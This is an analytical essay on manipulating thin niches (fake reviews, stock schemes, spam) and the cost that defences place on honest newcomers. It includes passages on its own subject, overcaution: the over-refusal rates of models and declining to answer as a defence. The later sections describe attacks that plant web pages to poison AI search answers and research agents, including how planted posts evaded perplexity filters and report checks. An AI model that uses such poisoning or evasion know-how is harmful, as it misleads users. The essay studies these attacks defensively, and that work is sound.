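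The real model estimates who cheats and who gets caught at the same time. It needs at least one factor that affects one but not the other. For example, a price that jumps at the close and falls back the next morning may alert a regulator, but the fall comes too late to influence the decision to cheat. The researchers estimated that about 1.1% of closing prices were manipulated, and that 308 to 326 instances went unprosecuted for every one prosecuted. On the 1% of stock-days when manipulation was most likely, the automated surveillance had an average 0.06% chance of catching it, compared with 4.5% on other days. Manipulators seem to choose moments when they are unlikely to be caught, so convictions are a poor guide to where they operate.

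These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and the 184 instances came from only eight legal cases, so a few unusual defendants could have influenced the results. But the correction moved the most likely targets away from the thinnest stocks, which changed the answer to this section's question. Studies of fake reviews and search spam seldom make a similar correction.

### The missing comparison

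Guerra and colleagues did not test well-covered subjects, because the empty subjects they tested already varied too much for a fair comparison. For example, two of their invented stories were attached to real events and appeared on new websites that the researchers had submitted to Google. The story about a start-up that tracked public spending was cited in eight of nine answers, while the one about a plastic made from fungus was cited in one.

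The researchers call for a separate experiment that "holds topic as constant as possible" while the amount of reliable information varies. Experimenters could invent many harmless subjects, such as fictional board games, and randomly assign each to have no honest pages, five or fifty. They would write those pages, add one false page about each subject, and put the same questions to the same AI search tools.

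Adding the honest pages to a single subject in stages would take less work, but the false page would always have arrived first, and early pages can keep their advantage. Random assignment avoids that problem, but search engines might not trust fifty pages that researchers wrote last month as much as decades of newspaper articles and medical advice.

Testing real subjects would be more realistic but harder to justify. Guerra and colleagues mention vaccine efficacy, where planted falsehoods could mislead people who need the answer. Their pages about invented subjects posed little risk of misleading anyone, and the researchers took the pages offline when the experiment ended.

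### Few visitors, until there are many

How often a niche is manipulated doesn't determine how much harm results. Suppose 100 people a year search for an obscure phrase and 75% of them see junk first, while a million search for a popular one and 1% of them do. The obscure query misleads up to 75 people and the popular one up to 10,000. If some event sends 200,000 people to the obscure query before anyone has cleaned it up, it could mislead up to 150,000. The query was just as vulnerable before the event, but few people saw the results. Even if they stayed obscure, a hundred thousand such queries would together expose 7.5 million people a year to junk, though each would affect only 75.

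By the same arithmetic, a large newspaper can distribute more AI-flagged text than a small one, even if a smaller share of its articles is flagged. Suppose the detector's rates of 9.3% and 1.7% apply to a paper that prints 5,000 copies and one that prints 500,000. For each article published, the small paper distributes an average of 465 copies of AI-flagged text and the large one 8,500. Readers of the small paper may still be worse off individually, because it could be the only publication that covers their town council, leaving them nothing to compare it with.

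Manipulators can sometimes profit without waiting for an event to draw a crowd. In Aggarwal and Wu's model, other traders look for signs that somebody has good information about a company. When there are more of these traders, they compete for shares, which makes it easier for a manipulator to sell at a high price. Their data fit this, since prices when manipulators sold were higher in stocks with more trading. A thin stock costs little to push up, but the manipulator's profit comes from the people who buy afterwards.

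One example is WAMEX Holdings, a company on the OTC Bulletin Board that said it planned to run an electronic trading system. According to the SEC, a group that included its chief executive issued false press releases and traded through accounts in other people's names to create the appearance of demand. Between December 1999 and June 2000 the price rose from $1.375 to as much as $22 a share, and the group sold 6.9 million shares for a profit of more than $24 million. The stock was obscure when the scheme began, and the publicity attracted the buyers.

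## What protects small niches, and what does it cost honest newcomers?

Aggarwal and Wu credit disclosure and trading rules with protecting the thinly traded NASDAQ Small Cap Market. Companies had to disclose more in return for that protection. Websites face a harder tradeoff. They can rarely distinguish an honest newcomer with ten reviews from a manipulator who bought ten, so most of their defences reduce the influence of anyone new.

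### Weighted averages and minimum counts

A weighted average gives every item some imaginary ratings to start with. If there are C of them, with an average of m, then an item with n real ratings scores

(C × m + sum of the real ratings)/(C + n)

If a ranking adds 50 imaginary 4.0-star ratings to each item's average, a new item with ten five-star ratings scores 4.17 stars instead of 5.0, whether those ten ratings are fake or genuine.

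The imaginary ratings compensate for having few real ones. A new item now needs 50 five-star fakes to reach 4.5, whereas one used to be enough. Honest items need just as many five-star ratings but collect them much more slowly. If one buyer in 20 leaves a rating, an item that sells 4 copies a week will take almost five years to collect the 50 ratings that a manipulator can buy over a weekend. An item that sells 10,000 copies a week will collect 500 in its first week.

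Weighting also protects a category less if all the items in it have few ratings:

| Established rival | Rival's weighted score | Five-star fakes a new item needs to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ratings averaging 4.5 | 4.45 | 42 |
| 50 ratings averaging 4.5 | 4.25 | 17 |
| 8 ratings averaging 4.5 | 4.07 | 4 |

With plain averages, a single fake would beat all three. Weighting is therefore good at keeping an obscure beekeeping manual off a list of the whole shop's best books, but poor at preventing manipulation within a list of beekeeping manuals.

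A shop can also refuse to rank an item until it has a minimum number of sales or ratings. If Amazon had required 25 sales for a best-seller badge, Underwood would have paid about $25 instead of $3 to get one for his 99-cent book, which is still cheap. Many categories would also often have had no best-seller. This may not matter much, since buyers learn very little from a badge for three sales.

A minimum is less effective against someone who can choose how to spread fake activity. If streaming services had paid nothing for songs with fewer than 1,000 plays a year, Michael Smith would still have been paid. His songs averaged about 13 plays a day, or 4,700 a year, which is nearly 1,200 on each of four services. With a higher minimum, he could have halved his catalogue and doubled the plays per song. An honest musician with 600 plays would lose the income, though at 0.3 cents a play that is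 less than $2.

### Earning influence

A recommender can also make each account earn its influence. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) summarize their work on the Influence Limiter, an algorithm that does this. Separately for each person who receives recommendations, the system records how far an account's rating of an item moved its prediction for that person. If the person later rates the same item, the system can calculate whether the account's rating improved or worsened the prediction. Improvements increase the account's allowance for future influence, and mistakes reduce it.

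The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate. Every new account starts with an allowance of c/n, so n fakes can do at most c damage in total. Copying the existing consensus earns nothing because it doesn't move the prediction. Resnick and Sami show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly, and their guarantee holds no matter how few raters are honest.

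The system discards part of the information in honest newcomers' ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). To see roughly why, suppose that every useful rating doubles an account's allowance and that full influence requires an allowance of 1. With c at 1 and n at 1,000 fakes, an account starts at 0.001 and needs ten useful ratings. With n at a million, it needs twenty, so guarding against a thousand times as many fakes only doubles the probation.

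They also proved that no algorithm with the same robustness can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Some fake accounts that rate at random will be right by luck, and it takes many ratings to tell them apart from well-informed raters. If a manipulator can create unlimited accounts, the system has to ignore everyone, which makes it useless. Any such defence therefore depends on accounts taking money or effort to create.

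In a thin niche, an enthusiast who rates three beekeeping manuals and nothing else may never finish probation. Feedback is also slow, since it arrives only when somebody else rates the same manual. The guarantee covers net damage across all items, so an account could build up credit by being helpful about popular novels and use it all to do damage on one obscure title. The total damage would stay within the limit, but the niche could suffer most of it. Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that their measure of damage leaves out a fake rating's indirect effects on later predictions.

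Changing the algorithm may be a gentler first step, because it doesn't single out new raters. Yan and Van Roy (2009) found in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* that the common nearest-neighbour algorithms can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two other classes, called linear and asymptotically linear, are relatively robust. The user-user algorithm that Lam and Riedl's fake accounts easily distorted is a nearest-neighbour algorithm.

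### Declining to answer

An AI search tool could decline to answer when it has too little evidence, so that a page no longer wins just because it has no competition.

Researchers usually test whether a system declines to answer when evidence is missing by deleting the passages that support the answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) does this for 400 questions from each of three datasets, comparing a system that retrieves loosely related passages with one in which the model writes strict keyword searches. The keyword system declined 82.8% of the questions, against 76.7% for the other, and gave unsupported wrong answers to 8.3%, against 12.8%. The paper's explanation is that repeated failures of a literal search are a clear sign that the evidence is missing.

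A planted page removes that sign, because a literal search for "Ulvexa" finds the seller's page. These tests therefore measure how a tool behaves when no page matches the search, which isn't the situation in a manipulated niche.

*MARO* (2026), a paper on answering questions about Korean policy reports, summarizes research finding that adding search can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. It also mentions a benchmark on which models were often either overconfident or overcautious.

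Too much caution can make a model less useful. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined an average of 25.9% of the questions it could have answered from the documents supplied, compared with 21.3% for a small Llama model and 12.0% for a large Qwen model. All three models are old now, but developers still have to choose how much evidence a model needs before it answers.

Suppose there are 1,000 obscure subjects with one page each, of which 900 are honest and 100 planted. A tool that declines to answer whenever it finds only one source blocks all 100 planted pages and all 900 honest ones. If it answers but warns that the page is unreliable, nine warnings in ten will be wrong. If it warns only that it found a single source, the warning will always be accurate, and an honest small business can tolerate it.

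Current tools warn users inconsistently. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT added a warning or hedge to 7 of the 13 answers that used planted content in response to sceptical questions, while Gemini did so for only 1 of 18 answers to neutral ones. Google has withdrawn its banner about unreliable results. Guerra and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people tire of generic warnings and that such warnings do little to correct beliefs. They recommend flagging thinly supported claims without dismissing legitimate minority views, and think that telling the two apart may require human judgement.

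### Counting sources and distrusting new ones

A stricter tool might require several independent sources, but independence is hard to establish. In the $14 purchase by Liu and colleagues, a tool would have found 13 sources by counting pages or five by counting websites, but all of them came from one seller.

Liu and colleagues list signs that could reveal this, including near-identical text, posts published within minutes of each other and accounts that suddenly change subject. They also suggest that AI search tools limit how much any one website contributes to an answer and give less weight to recent posts on sites where anyone can publish. They describe all these proposals as "unevaluated" and say the detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. Six of the ten companies they notified replied that they would consider the findings.

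A limit on each website's share would hurt a subject whose only knowledgeable community uses one forum, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Ignoring new posts for a month would have stopped Doubao from citing the purchased articles within the hour, but it would also have delayed the first honest report of a dangerous product. A patient manipulator could wait out the month, so the delay helps only if moderators use it to find and delete the fakes.

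A tool could avoid these judgements by ignoring open platforms. Zhang and colleagues tried this with one research agent, blocking eight sites such as Reddit and YouTube for all 176 questions. The average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the quality of its reports, as scored by another model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

That is a tiny loss, which seems at odds with Southern's claim that none of the defences worked without making the results worse for users. But the scores mostly reflect how well the agent writes, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and would hardly fall if first-hand experience were lost. That loss would probably be greatest for obscure compounds that only enthusiasts discuss. OpenAI's research agent already seems to avoid such sites, which received only 3 of its 748 citations, compared with about 12% of Gemini's.

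Screening individual posts would harm fewer honest users if it worked. Checking every post from the open platforms with a language model would add 7–11% to the number of model calls an agent makes, and checking every page would add 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many planted posts this would catch, but they did test a method that needs less computation. It uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The planted text was slightly more predictable than ordinary posts, so a filter that removes improbable text would have removed honest users' posts and kept the advertisements.

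Checking the finished report worked no better. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so a report with a planted recommendation was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to one another.

### Google's spam rules

Rules can make thin niches less profitable to manipulate by shortening the life of junk pages, and they make somebody responsible for finding those pages. Google's earlier policy covered automatically generated pages. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced its replacement, a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The new policy applies whether software, people or both made the pages.

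This is a sensible definition, because badly paid writers can also mass-produce pages for obscure searches. But it depends on purpose, which Google has to infer. An amateur naturalist who generates 5,000 short pages on moths from a database uses much the same method as a spammer who publishes 5,000 pages on moth repellent. The naturalist's pages comply with the policy because they help users, but software that looks for thousands of similar pages may still flag them.

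At the same time, Google also banned buying expired domains to exploit their old reputations and restricted publishing outsiders' pages on trusted sites to exploit those sites' rankings. Both rules address the advantage that Guerra and colleagues found for established websites. Google says in its current policies that it generally presumes a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. Honest newcomers with new domains don't benefit from that presumption, even if Google stops others from abusing it.

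Google's restriction on outsiders' pages now varies by region. Google may penalize the pages outside the European Economic Area, but within it may instead rank them on their own merits, separately from the host site. That seems fairer to a small publisher, who then competes with the page and not with a famous newspaper's reputation.

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers, without adding new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The change followed the BBC's hot-dog experiment, according to Ticong's *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026).

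Southern reports several difficulties with enforcing it. Google hasn't explained how it will do so, planted advice on a forum reads like real advice, and it is unclear where honest promotion ends and manipulation begins. Website owners have no tool that shows whether an AI answer used or ignored their pages, so an owner whose pages disappear from AI answers may never find out. In ordinary search, by contrast, when Google's staff penalize a site, they notify its owner, who can ask them to reconsider.

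Some signs suggest that enforcement is having an effect. The search consultant Lily Ray found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its results, made 38% fewer citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Of the AI answers that cited such a list, 83% left out the company that wrote it. Either finding could have causes other than spam enforcement. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, describes reports that a spam update that summer mainly caught mass-produced AI pages.

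Google has also been asking other websites to do more to prevent spam. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended its advice on preventing spam by users to cover tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. A large company can hire moderators, but a volunteer who runs a small hosting service may find it easier to close registration, which keeps out honest newcomers along with spammers.

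### Filtering training data

AI developers filter web text before training on it, which leaves fewer bad documents for the genuine ones to outweigh. But in a small language, even an accurate filter can let through more wrong pages than right ones. Suppose a collection of a billion pages includes 1,000 in Inari Saami. A language detector finds 95% of them and wrongly labels only one in 100,000 of the other pages as Inari Saami. The result is 950 real pages and about 10,000 mislabelled ones, so over 90% of the "Inari Saami" text is something else.

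The developer could make the detector stricter. If it wrongly labelled only one page in ten million, about 100 pages would be mislabelled. But if the stricter setting found only 60% of the genuine pages, the developer would lose 400 of the 1,000 that exist. A language with 100 million pages could lose the same share and still have 60 million.

Quality filters that favour pages resembling Wikipedia can fail in a similar way. In a language whose Wikipedia is mostly machine translation, they may discard a fluent speaker's informal blog. The results with perplexity suggest that this could happen in English too, since machine-made text is often more predictable than human writing.

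One advantage of a small language is that somebody can read everything. At a minute a page, a fluent speaker could check 1,000 pages in about 17 hours. The developer would have to find and pay that person, but the cost would be trivial compared with training a model. English has too much text for a similar check.

### Writing the missing pages

The defences above make junk less effective, but writing good pages also gives readers something better. It is the only defence here that directly fixes the shortage of competing content, and it does little harm to honest newcomers apart from giving them another competitor.

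Filling voids with reliable pages works only for voids that somebody has identified. A health agency could publish pages on rare medicines, outdated medical terms and every supplement on the market, but the seller of Ulvexa could rename the product that afternoon. Readers also have to find a new page and believe it. A hospital's page probably starts with an advantage, but a volunteer's page among twenty spam pages may rank anywhere. Even when research agents had genuine sources to read, they often adopted a planted conclusion.

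Suppose visits to a million niches follow Zipf's law, as their value did in the break-even example. At $500 a page, commercial publishers can cover their costs in about 100 niches. A charity with $10 million could pay for a page in each of the 20,000 busiest niches that remain. Those are only 2% of the neglected niches, but they receive about 58% of the visits to them.

If AI drafted the pages and an expert spent an hour checking each, the cost might fall to $50 a page. The same $10 million would then cover 200,000 niches and about 83% of visits. That is ten times as many pages, but it would increase coverage by less than half because the added niches have so few visitors. These figures depend on the assumed pattern of visits. If every niche were equally popular, the money would cover 2% of visits at the higher cost and 20% at $50 a page.

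Publishing 200,000 AI-drafted pages would also look a lot like scaled content abuse. Google's definition exempts pages made to help users, but the charity would depend on Google recognizing its purpose.

Advertising is a poor way to fund this work because it pays spammers equally well. Libraries have funded editors for the Scottish Gaelic and Welsh Wikipedias, and public health agencies have an obvious reason to write about rare medicines. Search and AI companies are better placed to pay, since they can see which questions people ask and how little their systems find. The funding will have to continue after the pages are written. If checking and updating each page costs $50 a year, the 20,000 pages that cost $10 million to write will need another $1 million every year.
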